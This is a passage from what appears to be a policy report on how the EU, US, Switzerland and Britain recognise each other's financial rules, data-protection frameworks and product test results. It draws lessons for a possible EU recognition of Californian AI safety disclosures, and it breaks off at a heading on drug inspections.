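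The Commission first studies the foreign rules and how the home regulator supervises firms, often with help from the EU's financial supervisory authorities. Like the CFTC, it says it judges foreign rules by their outcomes, but it requires them to achieve the EU's outcomes "in full". It wants stronger assurances from "high-impact" countries, whose markets EU firms use heavily. If satisfied, it drafts an implementing act, a binding decision under an existing law. It generally publishes the draft for 30 days of comments, and member states' representatives vote on it before the Commission adopts it.

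A country can ask the European Commission for an assessment but has no right to one, or to a favorable decision even if it proves it meets every criterion. The Commission also considers sanctions, money laundering, tax policy and "other relevant external policy priorities". It can recognize only part of a country's regime, attach conditions or set an expiry date. It can also suspend or withdraw a decision, and it does not have to give firms a transition period.

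### The clearing-house deal of 2016

A clearing house bears the loss if either side of a trade defaults, so it collects margin from its members. European banks used American clearing houses, but the EU's European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) could recognize them only after the European Commission had found the CFTC's rules equivalent. Gibson Dunn (2016) explained that without that finding, EU firms would probably have left the American clearing houses to avoid heavy capital charges.

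The Commission and the CFTC negotiated for more than three years before announcing a deal on 10 February 2016. Each side's rules were stricter in some respects. The CFTC's chairman explained in Massad (2016), *Statement of Chairman Timothy Massad Regarding Common Approach for Transatlantic CCPs*, that American rules typically required more margin for customers' trades, while some EU standards required more for the members' own trades.

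Each side moved toward the other's rules where those were stricter. The CFTC's *The U.S. Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the European Commission* (2016) sets out the terms. American clearing houses that wanted EU recognition had to collect enough margin on members' own exchange-traded positions to cover losses over the two days it might take to close them out. They also had to limit jumps in margin demands during a crisis and hold enough resources to survive the default of their two largest members. The European Commission exempted American farm contracts traded and cleared within the United States, which mattered to farmers and posed little risk to the rest of the financial system.

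In return, CFTC staff proposed to let European clearing houses meet many American requirements by following EU rules, and to simplify their registration. ESMA was already consulting on whether they could use a customer margin standard similar to the American one.

Legally, the deal was two unilateral decisions that the two sides agreed to complete within the same timeframe. The Commission adopted its equivalence decision in March, and the CFTC voted unanimously for its own on 16 March, according to Massad (2016), *Statement of CFTC Chairman Timothy Massad regarding Substituted Compliance Determination*. They also faced a deadline of 21 June 2016, when EU firms would have to start clearing certain interest-rate derivatives and would need to know which clearing houses they could use.

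The deal probably succeeded because the dispute was only about clearing. Officials who disagreed about margin could change the margin rules, and firms on both sides would have suffered if the talks had failed.

### The Swiss stock exchanges

From January 2018, EU law required investment firms to use an EU platform, or a foreign one that the Commission had found equivalent, when trading most shares that were regularly traded in the EU. Suppose a broker in Frankfurt wanted to buy shares in Nestlé, the Swiss food company. The shares traded mostly in Zurich but also on EU platforms, so the rule applied. Without an equivalence decision for Swiss exchanges, the broker could no longer have bought the shares in Zurich.

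The European Commission adopted *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2017/2441* (2017) on 21 December 2017. It found that Switzerland met all four conditions in the law: Swiss authorities licensed and supervised the exchanges effectively, the exchanges had clear rules for admitting shares, companies published enough information for investors, and Swiss law prohibited insider dealing and market manipulation. But the Commission limited the decision to one year and said that any extension would depend "in particular" on progress toward an agreement on a common institutional framework for the treaties that give Switzerland access to the EU's single market.

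The member states had asked for this link in February 2017, when they concluded that Switzerland must accept the framework before the EU gave it further market access. Twenty-seven of the 28 backed the one-year decision. The Swiss government immediately condemned the decision, according to Agence Europe's *Equivalency of stock exchanges*.

The Commission had recently recognized American exchanges without such a link. According to The National Law Review, the Commission justified the difference by saying that Swiss shares traded much more widely in the EU and that Switzerland's closer commercial ties with the EU required a special framework. Heavier trading was a good reason to examine Swiss supervision more carefully, but a weaker one for making recognition depend on a treaty, since the Commission had already examined and approved that supervision.

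By late 2018, negotiators had a full draft of the treaty. On 7 December, the Swiss government declined to approve it and began consulting the cantons, political parties and unions, as ING's *Swiss decide not to decide* (2018) reported. Two weeks later, *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2018/2047* (2018) repeated the finding that Swiss rules met all four conditions but extended recognition by only six months. Switzerland had not approved the treaty by 30 June 2019, and the European Commission let recognition expire.

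The Swiss government had prepared for this by adopting a countermeasure in November 2018. From 1 July 2019, it banned EU platforms from trading shares in Swiss companies. The ban exploited the wording of the EU rule, which covered only shares regularly traded in the EU. Once the ban had stopped that trading, the rule no longer applied to Nestlé, and the broker in Frankfurt could keep buying the shares in Zurich.

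More than 300 Swiss shares stopped trading on EU platforms that day, according to Global Trading's *Minimal Disruption In Swiss Equity Trading Volumes, So Far*. The chief executive of the main Swiss exchange, SIX, told Reuters that the domestic market's share of trading had risen from 70 percent to almost 100 percent (Mason (2019), *EU row with Bern*). Those percentages presumably exclude trades that banks arrange off exchanges. With those trades included, SIX's share rose from 37 percent in June to 52.7 percent in September, according to The Trade's *The only game in town*.

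SIX's chief executive said the EU had hoped to hold Switzerland "hostage" and had failed: "We now have all the volume." He nevertheless thought investors would suffer in the long run if they had only one place to trade. The exchange's own analysis, *Finding a New Balance* (Reuss, 2020), found no fall in total trading and no lasting harm to prices, though SIX had an obvious interest in that conclusion. The law firm Loyens & Loeff notes that fees were sometimes higher in Switzerland and that Swiss companies could no longer list their shares in the EU as well.

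The pressure did not produce the treaty either. Switzerland broke off the negotiations in May 2021. By then, trading in Swiss shares had resumed in London, because Britain had left the EU's single market and the Swiss ban no longer applied there.

The EU ended most of the dispute over Swiss shares by changing its own law. Since March 2024, its trading rule has covered only shares with identification codes issued in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Most Swiss shares have Swiss codes, so EU firms can buy them in Zurich without an equivalence decision. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council to remove EU from stock exchange protection list* (2025) announced that Switzerland would end its countermeasure from 1 May 2025.

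Switzerland has not regained equivalence, however, and EU firms still cannot trade European shares on the Swiss exchange, according to Bloomberg's *Swiss End EU Stock Market Restrictions as Relations Improve*. Switzerland and the EU have since negotiated a new package of treaties. Swissinfo's *EU states say new deals only viable path in relations with Switzerland* (2026) reported that EU member states maintained in June 2026 that the package was the only way to develop relations. In September, the upper house of the Swiss parliament approved the package in principle by 29 votes to 15 and sent it to the lower house, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss Senate gives clear backing to EU treaty package* (2026).

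### Britain after Brexit

Britain had applied the EU's financial rules as a member state, so when it left the single market at the end of 2020, its rules were still almost identical. The Commission nevertheless recognized them for only some purposes.

The Commission recognized British clearing houses, which handled most euro-denominated clearing, because European banks could not quickly move that business elsewhere. Recognition was temporary, but the Commission extended it to June 2025 and then to 30 June 2028, as A&O Shearman's *Commission Implementing Decision extends temporary equivalence of UK CCPs* (2025) reported. The Commission regards the EU's dependence on London as a risk to financial stability and wants time to build up clearing in the EU. EU Reporter's *Commission extends time-limited equivalence for UK central counterparties* describes the latest extension as giving time to apply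 a new EU law meant to make European clearing more attractive. The Commission also recognized British securities depositories, which settle trades and record ownership, but only until June 2021.

The Commission did not recognize British share-trading platforms, so EU investors could not use them to trade shares in companies such as Airbus. More than €6 billion of daily trading in EU shares left London at the start of 2021, according to Bloomberg's *Amsterdam topples London as Europe's share-trading hub* (2021). Business Recorder's *Amsterdam displaces London as Europe's top stocks centre after Brexit* (2021) gives the daily averages.

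| City | Average daily share trading in 2020 | Average daily share trading in January 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| London | €17.5 billion | €8.6 billion |
| Amsterdam | €2.6 billion | €9.2 billion |

The business could move quickly partly because Cboe, a large exchange operator, already had platforms in both cities. The EU therefore gave up little by withholding recognition and gained trading for its own markets. In clearing, the EU's own banks would have paid much of the cost of withholding recognition, and the EU kept granting extensions. This suggests that the Commission's decisions depended less on the quality of British rules than on how much the EU needed the service.

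Britain's financial industry has done well despite losing access. The Business Times' *After the fracture* (2026) reported in June that employment in the City of London was near a record high and that banks were making record profits, helped by higher interest rates and deregulation. These totals do not measure how much more business London would have had with recognition.

The UK finance industry is divided over what to ask for now. Investment funds want closer links with Europe, while banks want to protect their autonomy, according to Economía Digital's *El deshielo del Brexit divide a la City* (2026). In June 2026, the lobby group UK Finance said that banks wanted to formalize parts of a 2023 UK–EU memorandum on financial cooperation but did not want to rejoin the single market, according to Reuters' *British finance sector demands closer ties with Europe ahead of UK-EU summit* (2026).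 Prime Minister Andy Burnham's government has since begun talks with the EU on easing barriers. A newsletter that Tapper (2026) reposted in *Do you think the EU will shift position on the City?* describes a common view in the industry that the sector is too big to take its rules from anyone else.

### Withdrawal because the rules differed

On 29 July 2019, four weeks after Swiss recognition expired, the Commission withdrew equivalence from Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada and Singapore for an ordinary regulatory reason. Their rules on credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay, no longer met the EU's own rules, which it had tightened in 2013.

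The five countries decided not to change their laws because the business at stake was too small to justify it. The Commission told them beforehand that it intended to withdraw recognition, gave them a chance to respond, and published the draft decisions for four weeks of comment. On the same day, it renewed recognition for Hong Kong, Japan, Mexico and the United States.

These were the Commission's first repeals of equivalence decisions. Each of the five governments could have kept recognition by amending its rules on rating agencies, and could judge whether that was worthwhile. Switzerland could not keep recognition by amending its stock exchange rules, because the Commission had already found them equivalent. It could do so only by making concessions on how its single-market treaties with the EU would work.

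### The case for discretion

The Commission defends its discretion mainly as a way to manage risk. When EU firms rely heavily on a foreign market, the effects of poor supervision there can spread to the EU, and European taxpayers or investors may bear the losses. The Commission therefore does not want to give foreign governments a right to recognition that it might later regret. It also argues that financial laws differ too much for a uniform procedure, and that recognition should not undermine EU policy on matters such as sanctions and money laundering.

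Some of this is persuasive, since a country that shelters money launderers may be an unreliable partner in supervising banks even if its banking rules look sound on paper. But the same reasoning can justify almost any demand, because "external policy priorities" has no clear limit. The institutional agreement with Switzerland may have been important to the EU, but the EU did not explain in either of its decisions on Switzerland how the lack of an agreement made trading in Zurich riskier.

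The Commission also says regular monitoring makes withdrawal less likely, because officials can find differences early and resolve them. It handled the credit rating cases this way, even though the countries chose not to adapt. Monitoring could not have helped Switzerland, because officials had found no difference to resolve.

Critics want recognition to be more predictable. In its Brexit proposals of July 2018, the British government asked for a transparent method of assessment, consultation before either side withdrew equivalence, and clear notice periods. When recognition ends, a firm may have to move staff, find a new clearing house or rewrite contracts, so it will hesitate to build a business on recognition that could end within weeks. Published reasons would also help, because the other government could correct mistakes or change the rule that caused the problem.

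If a foreign regulator stops supervising its firms during a crisis, the Commission cannot give a year's notice before withdrawing recognition, because it has to protect EU investors sooner. An emergency exception would solve this, provided the law limited it to risks from the firms or markets concerned. Otherwise, the Commission could call a diplomatic dispute an emergency.

The Commission has accepted some of these demands. It now generally consults on draft decisions and publishes a list of its decisions. But its 2019 policy set stricter requirements for high-impact countries, as a European Parliament analysis noted (Deslandes, Dias and Magnus (2019), *Third country equivalence in EU banking and financial regulation*). The policy also left the Commission free to withdraw recognition at its discretion.

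### What would have protected Switzerland?

The safeguards that critics request most often, written reasons and advance notice, would have made little difference to Switzerland because it already had both. The Commission explained both decisions in writing, and the first gave the Swiss 18 months' warning, which they used to design the countermeasure. The warning limited the damage, but Switzerland still lost recognition.

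Removing the expiry date would have helped more. Because recognition expired automatically, the Commission could end it by doing nothing. Without an expiry date, the Commission would have had to propose a repeal and put it to a vote of the member states. Governments that had asked for the link to the treaty might well have voted for the repeal. A fixed review date would have given the Commission the same chance to check Swiss rules, but kept recognition in place unless it found a problem.

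The most effective safeguard would have been a legal limit on the grounds for refusing or ending recognition. If the Commission could have considered only the four conditions in the law, its own findings would have given it no reason to stop recognizing Swiss exchanges. The limit would have had to cover the first decision too, or the Commission could have refused recognition on other grounds in 2017.

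A mutual agreement could also have made recognition harder to use as leverage, since each side would have had something to lose. Britain and Switzerland later signed one, the Berne Financial Services Agreement, covering much of their financial business. It does not give firms an automatic right of access, but Loyens & Loeff describes it as a stable and predictable basis for recognition, with structured cooperation between supervisors.

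An AI recognition decision could include similar limits. For example, a decision by the AI Office to accept Californian reports could allow withdrawal only if California changed its disclosure rules, stopped enforcing them or failed to share promised information. It could also set a review date instead of an expiry date and keep reports valid if developers filed them before a withdrawal took effect. Developers would then know which documents to prepare for their next model.

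Recognition of AI disclosures would be a weaker bargaining tool than recognition of a stock exchange, because a developer that lost it would only have to go back to filing under both sets of rules. But the host would lose little by carrying out a threat to withdraw it. EU banks' need for British clearing houses has protected the recognition of those clearing houses. AI disclosure has no obvious equivalent, so the written limits on withdrawal would matter more.

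## What happens when a court reviews the decision?

The EU's Court of Justice can strike down a recognition decision even if the European Commission wants to keep it. In 2015 and 2020, the court struck down two decisions that let companies send personal data from the EU to the United States, and an appeal over a third is pending. A company could have followed every rule in the first two and still immediately lost that legal basis for its transfers, because the court's main objection was to American surveillance law.

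### How self-certification works

The EU restricts transfers of personal data abroad so that companies cannot escape its privacy rules by moving the data. The Commission can lift the restriction for a country by issuing an adequacy decision, which finds that the country's protection is "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. The United States has no general federal privacy law for the Commission to assess, so the EU and the US built a scheme that individual companies join.

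Suppose an engineering firm in Munich wants to use payroll software from a company in Ohio. The Ohio company publicly declares that it will follow privacy principles, including ones on security and passing data to others. It renews this declaration every year with the US Commerce Department, which puts the company on a public list. The Munich firm can then send its employees' data to Ohio. This is called self-certification because the Ohio company vouches for its own compliance.

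Joining is voluntary, but if the Ohio company breaks its promise, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, can treat that as a deceptive business practice. The CFTC does not let swap dealers volunteer to follow foreign rules, because no regulator could make them comply. Self-certification avoids that problem because the home regulator can enforce the promise. California's SB 53 similarly requires a large AI developer to follow the framework it publishes.

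Few complaints reach the FTC. Alex Greenstein, who runs the scheme at the Commerce Department, said that the company must answer a complaint first, and that an independent dispute body and binding arbitration come next (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*). The scheme had more than 3,700 participants in November 2026, according to the same article.

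The two governments have built three versions of the scheme.

| Framework | Commission decision | Main protection against US surveillance | Result in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Harbor | July 2000 | None; the principles gave way to national security | Struck down on 6 October 2015 |
| Privacy Shield | July 2016 | Written assurances and an ombudsperson in the State Department | Struck down on 16 July 2020 |
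| Data Privacy Framework | July 2023 | A presidential order and a special review court | Upheld on 3 September 2025; appeal pending |

### Why Safe Harbor fell

In 2013, Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was collecting data from large American internet companies. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, then asked the Irish data protection regulator to stop Facebook's Irish subsidiary from sending his data to the United States. The regulator refused to investigate, because the Commission had already found Safe Harbor adequate. Schrems challenged the refusal in the Irish High Court, which referred the case to the Court of Justice.

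The Court of Justice ruled that national regulators must examine such complaints, although only the Court can invalidate a Commission decision. It then invalidated Safe Harbor on a fairly narrow ground, because the Commission had never found that the United States in fact ensured adequate protection through its laws or international commitments. The Commission had approved principles that bound participating companies but not the American government, and the companies had to set those principles aside when national security required it.

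The court also explained what a proper assessment would have had to consider. A law violates the essence of the right to privacy if it gives authorities general access to the content of communications, and it violates the essence of the right to judicial protection if it gives people no legal means to see, correct or erase their data. The court did not need to examine Safe Harbor's privacy principles. The Commission had criticized Safe Harbor's transparency and enforcement in 2013, but better conduct by the companies would not have changed the ruling.

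### Why Privacy Shield fell

For Privacy Shield, the Commission obtained stricter duties for companies, written assurances from American officials about the limits of surveillance, and an ombudsperson to whom Europeans could complain. Schrems had meanwhile revised his complaint against Facebook, and the Irish courts sent a second case to the Court of Justice.

Much of this case concerned Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. As the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains, it let US agencies target foreigners abroad by requiring American communications companies to help. A special court approved the procedures for up to a year at a time but did not approve individual targets.

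The Court of Justice found two defects. First, neither Section 702 nor the presidential order on surveillance outside the United States limited collection to what was strictly necessary, so the interference with privacy was disproportionate. Second, Europeans could not go to American courts to enforce the limits that did exist. The ombudsperson could not make up for this, because she belonged to the State Department and had no clear power to bind the intelligence agencies.

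The Ohio payroll company could not have fixed either defect. Encrypting its files and training its staff would not have narrowed Section 702 or given its customers' employees a right to sue the National Security Agency.

### What did companies do?

After the court struck down Safe Harbor, many companies switched to standard contractual clauses. These are model contracts, approved by the Commission, in which the foreign recipient promises to protect the data. Europe's privacy regulators held off on coordinated enforcement until the end of January 2016. Hamburg's regulator later fined Adobe, Unilever and the drinks company Punica for switching too late, but no fine exceeded €11,000.

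In 2020, the court allowed no grace period, so more than 5,300 companies immediately lost the use of Privacy Shield. The court upheld the standard clauses, but required companies to check whether the law of the receiving country allowed the recipient to keep its promises. The same surveillance law that had led the court to strike down Privacy Shield therefore also threatened the contracts that replaced it. Companies commissioned legal assessments, and some added encryption or kept more data in Europe, but most of the data presumably kept flowing.

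In May 2023, the Irish regulator fined Facebook's parent company, Meta, €1.2 billion for transfers it had made under the clauses and ordered it to suspend those transfers within months. The Commission adopted the third framework before the deadline, so Meta did not have to stop.

### The order of 2022 and the review court

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14086 in October 2022 to meet the court's two objections. It requires American intelligence agencies to limit their collection of communications to what is necessary and proportionate for listed purposes, and it created a new way for foreigners to complain.

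If an employee of the Munich firm suspects that an American agency has unlawfully collected her data, she can complain to her German regulator, which forwards the complaint to Washington. She does not have to prove that anyone collected it. A civil liberties officer in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence investigates. If she is dissatisfied, she can ask the Data Protection Review Court to review the case. Three judges from outside the government decide it, with a special advocate to argue for her interests, and the agencies must obey their ruling. The judges will not tell her whether she was under surveillance, only that they found no violation or that they ordered a remedy.

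Despite its name, the review court is part of the Justice Department. The Attorney General appoints its judges and can remove them only for reasons such as misconduct. These protections come from the president's order and a department regulation, so a later administration could change them without Congress. The privacy campaign group noyb, which Schrems founded, emphasizes this weakness in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*.

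### The Latombe judgment

Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, challenged the third framework in September 2023. He argued that the review court was not independent and that American agencies could still collect data in bulk without prior authorization. The EU's General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice, dismissed his case on 3 September 2025.

The General Court found that the rules on appointing and removing the review court's judges made it independent enough. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the General Court also held that judicial review after bulk collection was sufficient and that the review court provided it. Latombe had also challenged American rules on automated decisions and data security, but the General Court rejected those arguments because an adequacy decision does not require identical protection (Clifford Chance, 2025).

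The date on which the General Court judged American law may matter more than any of these findings. The court confirmed that the United States provided adequate protection when the Commission adopted its decision in July 2023, as King & Spalding's *Framework Intact, For Now* (2025) points out. The legal blog EU Law Analysis (2025) argues that this departed from earlier judgments, which had considered the situation at the time of the appeal. The difference may come from the type of case. Latombe asked the court to annul the decision, and EU courts ordinarily judge such requests on the facts at adoption, while Schrems's cases came from a national court that had asked whether a decision was valid. Either way, the General Court did not have to consider later events.

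Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025. According to the notice on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, he asked the Court of Justice to annul the adequacy decision or, failing that, send the case back. The Court had not ruled as of November 2026.

### What has changed in Washington?

*The European Commission’s Rejection of Latombe* (Nash, 2025) called the framework politically fragile and vulnerable to shifts in Washington. Three parts of the American system the framework depends on have changed since 2023.

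The earliest change was at the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an American watchdog that Biden's order invites to review the complaint system every year. In January 2025, the Trump administration fired the board's three Democrats, leaving one member on a board that needs three to act. A federal judge ruled in May that two of the firings were illegal (Nextgov, *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body*, 2025). The D.C. Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, suspended that ruling while it considered the government's appeal. It then put the case on hold to await a Supreme Court decision (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, 2025). The appeal was apparently still undecided on 13 November 2026, when the Brennan Center, a legal research group, published James's *Court Should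 Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (2026). The firings left the review court open but weakened the body meant to check whether it works.

In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided 6–3 on 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court overturned a 1935 precedent and held that the president can dismiss FTC commissioners without cause. The same day, noyb called on the Commission to withdraw the adequacy decision. It argues that EU treaty law requires an independent authority to oversee data protection, and that a country whose protection is deemed equivalent must have one too. It says the Commission relied on the FTC 259 times in its decision.

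Part of noyb's argument is strong. The Court of Justice has interpreted independence strictly inside the EU. In 2010, it found that Germany had broken EU law by letting state governments supervise the regulators that oversee companies' use of data. In 2017, it applied the requirement abroad too, objecting to a draft agreement on sending air passengers' data to Canada partly because it did not fully guarantee oversight by an independent authority. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, also asked the Commission in July to review the framework. Its chair pointed out that the adequacy decision mentions the old limits on firing commissioners. But the Court of Justice has not ruled on whether the FTC is independent enough now that the president can dismiss its commissioners at will.

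American and European officials who oversee the framework say the ruling does not threaten it. Greenstein told a conference in November that the FTC could still enforce companies' promises. Louisa Klingvall of the Commission said the ruling mainly concerned the commercial side of the framework rather than government access to data, and that the Commission's assessment was continuing. Her distinction is accurate. The judgments on Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield struck down those frameworks over government access, so a challenge based on *Slaughter* would raise a question they did not settle. *Datentransfers in die USA* (Rath, 2026) reported that Schrems announced a new lawsuit in July, but he had not filed it by mid-November, according to Duball.

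Section 702 has also expired. Congress extended it briefly twice in April 2026, then let it lapse on 12 June. Surveillance continues because the law keeps existing authorizations in force until they run out. The surveillance court approved the current ones on 17 March 2026, according to the Brennan Center, so they last until March 2027. Sledge (2026) reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that senior Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted to renew the law before the new Congress meets. Their opponents want a warrant requirement for searches of Americans' messages, which would do little for Europeans. As of 18 November, Congress had not decided whether to include the renewal in the annual defense bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

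If Congress does nothing, American agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target whose communications they collect under the surveillance act. That would address much of what the Court of Justice objected to in 2020. However, two senior Republican senators have asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. Surveillance under such an order, without the special court's approval, could be harder to defend before the Court of Justice than Section 702 was.

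### Why is essential equivalence so strict?

The CFTC decides which gaps matter when it compares foreign capital rules with its own. The European Commission has much less freedom when it judges foreign privacy protections, because the Court of Justice reviews its decisions against the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which the Commission cannot relax for the sake of trade or good relations.

In 2015, the court said the test allows another country to protect data by different means than the EU's, provided they are effective in practice. But a country cannot make up for a serious gap in one right with strengths elsewhere. Even if the FTC had doubled its fines on companies that broke their promises, Europeans would still have had no remedy against surveillance. The court also said that it would review adequacy decisions strictly, and that the Commission must check periodically whether they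 are still justified.

This test probably would not apply to a decision on AI disclosures. It comes from data protection law and the Charter rights behind it, while a model report mostly describes a company's tests and safeguards. If the AI Office accepted a Californian report, an EU court would more likely ask whether the Commission had the legal power to do so, whether it gave adequate reasons and whether it made an obvious error. Courts usually leave technical judgments to the Commission when they apply that standard.

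The stricter rules could still apply if an incident report contains personal data, such as the name of an employee or a victim. The AI Office would then have to follow EU data protection rules before sending the report to a California agency. The Data Privacy Framework would not help, because it covers companies on the Commerce Department's list, not state agencies. The AI Office could avoid most of the problem by removing names first.

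If EU lawmakers allowed recognition of foreign AI reports that were "essentially equivalent", the Court of Justice might interpret those words as it did in the privacy cases. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by choosing another term and defining it.

Whatever its wording, a recognition decision could repeat the basic flaw of Safe Harbor, where the Commission examined companies' promises but paid too little attention to the law around them. Before relying on Californian reports, the AI Office would need to examine whether California enforces SB 53 and whether Congress is about to override it. *Slaughter* would matter less in California, because the ruling concerns the president's power over federal agencies and does not let him dismiss the state's Attorney General.

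### Who could sue?

A member state, the Council or the European Parliament can ask the EU courts to annul a Commission decision without showing that it affects them. Anyone else challenging a decision addressed to others usually has to show that it concerns them directly and individually, which is difficult. Under the *Plaumann* test, set in a 1963 case, a decision concerns applicants individually only if it affects them in a way that sets them apart from everyone else. For some general rules, they need to show only direct concern.

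Law professor Theodore Christakis predicted on the Cross-Border Data Forum that the Court of Justice would reject Latombe's appeal because the adequacy decision does not single him out. He uses online services like millions of other people. Hogan Lovells' *Transatlantic data transfers* notes that the General Court had avoided this issue by ruling on the substance. If Christakis is right, the Court of Justice could reject the appeal without deciding whether the framework is valid.

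Schrems did not need to pass that test. He complained to a national regulator, and an Irish court then asked the Court of Justice whether the Commission's decision was valid. Ordinary people can use this route because EU privacy law lets anyone complain about how their own data is handled. Unlike a direct challenge, it has no two-month deadline, so someone can challenge an adequacy decision years after it was adopted.

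There would be fewer such ways to challenge an AI recognition decision. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models itself, so a complaint about a model report would seldom reach a national court that could refer the question. A resident of Munich would struggle to show that the AI Office had harmed her in particular by accepting a Californian report. A European developer might have a better case if it had to file a full model report while an American competitor filed a shorter one, but it would still have to show that the decision affected it differently from other developers. The most likely challengers are therefore a member state or the Parliament, either of which could sue if it thought the decision exceeded the Commission's powers.

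It may be easier to bring a case in California's courts, which sometimes let residents sue to make a state agency perform a public duty even if they have no personal stake in the outcome. If the state accepted a confidential European report in place of a published one, a transparency group could argue that the agency had no power to waive a duty the legislature created for the public's benefit.

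## When have regulators accepted each other's inspectors and test results?

A regulator can keep all its own rules and still let a foreign laboratory check whether a product meets them. Suppose a French company wants to sell a cordless phone in the United States. A laboratory in France tests the phone against American limits on radio interference, and the American regulator accepts the result.

Governments accept foreign test results far more often than foreign rules. Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans (2016), in *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation*, counted more than 130 mutual recognition agreements on conformity assessment. They found only two arrangements in which countries broadly accept each other's product rules, one within the EU and one between Australia and New Zealand. Both depend on unusually deep economic integration.

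The more modest kind of recognition also saves companies less. Nicolaidis and Shaffer point out in *Transnational Mutual Recognition Regimes* (2005) that when two sets of rules differ, a manufacturer may still have to test its product twice, even if one laboratory does both tests. The laboratory has to train its staff in both sets of rules, and the manufacturer may need separate production lines.

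### The 1998 agreement

The EU and the United States tried this approach in six industries through their *Agreement on Mutual Recognition between the European Community and the United States* (1998). A government body on each side would vouch for laboratories and inspectors in its own territory and keep checking them, but neither side agreed to accept the other's standards. When one side proposed a laboratory, the other had 60 days to confirm it or contest it with evidence. If the two sides could not settle a later dispute about a laboratory's competence, the side that complained could have the laboratory suspended after about 20 days. Regulators would normally keep accepting results from before the suspension, and they could still pull an unsafe product from the market.

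| Annex | What the host agreed to accept | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Telecom equipment | Laboratory tests and certificates | It went into operation |
| Electromagnetic compatibility (interference between devices) | Laboratory tests and certificates | It went into operation |
| Electrical safety | Laboratory tests and certificates | The EU suspended it in 2003 |
| Medical devices | Reports on factories and some products, mostly by private bodies in Europe | It never worked |
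| Drug manufacturing | Government inspectors' reports on factories | It failed, and a new annex replaced it in 2017 |
| Recreational boats | Conformity assessments | It had stopped operating by 2006 |

### Why the telecom annexes worked

Under the US-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement, regulators were to spend two years examining test reports from each other's laboratories and telling applicants exactly what was missing. The telecom and interference annexes could start after that only if enough laboratories had also been accepted under the electrical safety annex, and too few ever were. According to USTR's *1998 U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement Joint Committee Decisions*, the committee that ran the agreement amended the transition terms, presumably to remove this link. The US standards agency, NIST, still vouches for American laboratories under the telecom and interference annexes.

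These laboratories could prove their competence fairly easily because they measured a device's emissions against a numerical limit. The American telecom regulator was also opening its certification work to private bodies at the time, so accepting European ones was a smaller step. Correia de Brito and colleagues add that telecom companies had strong reasons to cooperate because their equipment has to work together and delays are costly in international supply chains.

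Even so, the two working annexes covered only about a fifth of the trade the whole agreement was expected to cover. The EU also made them less useful to American exporters in 2000, when it let manufacturers of most telecom equipment declare for themselves that their products met its rules.

### Why electrical safety failed

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires most electrical equipment used in American workplaces to be approved by independent laboratories. Under the 1998 annex, OSHA would recognize European laboratories and rely on European authorities to inspect them on site. According to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 21 January 2003 suspending the Community obligations* (2003), OSHA did not rely on those inspections. The Council concluded that the United States had broken its obligations, and suspended the EU's own.

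That is the EU's account, but OSHA's usual practice makes it plausible. OSHA's *Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories; Supplier's Declaration of Conformity* (2010) explains that OSHA visits each laboratory before recognizing it and audits it on site every year. American law also requires OSHA's safety rules to give workers a high degree of protection. The annex called for OSHA to hand over the visits, but said only that OSHA "will consider" the necessary changes to American law. Trade negotiators had apparently promised something OSHA had not agreed to do.

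In 2007 and 2008, the Commission went further and proposed that OSHA let manufacturers declare their own electrical products safe, as the EU does. OSHA refused in 2010 because it found no good evidence that this would protect American workers well enough, though it said it was not calling the system inadequate for Europe. ECIPE's *Calling on the EU-US Trade and Technology Council*, a think tank's proposal, has since suggested adding an annex for machinery and electrical equipment.

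### Why medical devices failed

In Europe, private companies certify most medical devices that need outside approval. Under the annex, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would have accepted these companies' reports on manufacturers' quality systems and their evaluations of certain products before sale (FDA, 1998). But the FDA first had to find each company equivalent, after a three-year transition of joint training and trial inspections.

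Dickinson (1997), in *FDA Confronts Mutual Recognition Reality*, reported that EU and US officials had not settled their differences by the planned signing date in May 1997. The FDA at first wanted every European conformity assessment body to pledge three auditors for training but later dropped the demand, according to Clinica's *FDA reduces training requirements for European CABs under new written procedures*. A later Clinica article, *EU/US devices trade agreement not yet awhile*, reported that the formal listing of these bodies was still incomplete. Manufacturers probably did not press hard for the agreement, because the FDA does not charge for a routine inspection and a private body does.

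Consumer groups opposed the annex on principle. The *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001) from TACD, a coalition of American and European groups, called it unacceptable to shift a regulator's duties to private companies in another country and warned that weaker oversight would help industry evade the rules. The objection has some force because manufacturers choose and pay their certifiers. But it applies equally to private certifiers at home, and a regulator can partly address it by checking the certifiers itself.

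Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States keep their own rules, but a private auditor checks a factory against all five countries' requirements in one visit. The regulators jointly assess the auditors, and the FDA accepts the audit in place of its own routine inspection.

Recognition of device certifiers can also become a bargaining tool. In May 2021, on the day Switzerland broke off its treaty talks with the EU, Swiss certifiers lost EU recognition for medical devices. New Swiss devices of medium or high risk then needed a certificate from a certifier in the EU (GMP Compliance, *EU-Switzerland*). A treaty package now before the Swiss parliament would restore recognition (Chambers, *Mutual recognition of medical devices between the EU and Switzerland*, 2026).

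### How drug inspections recovered

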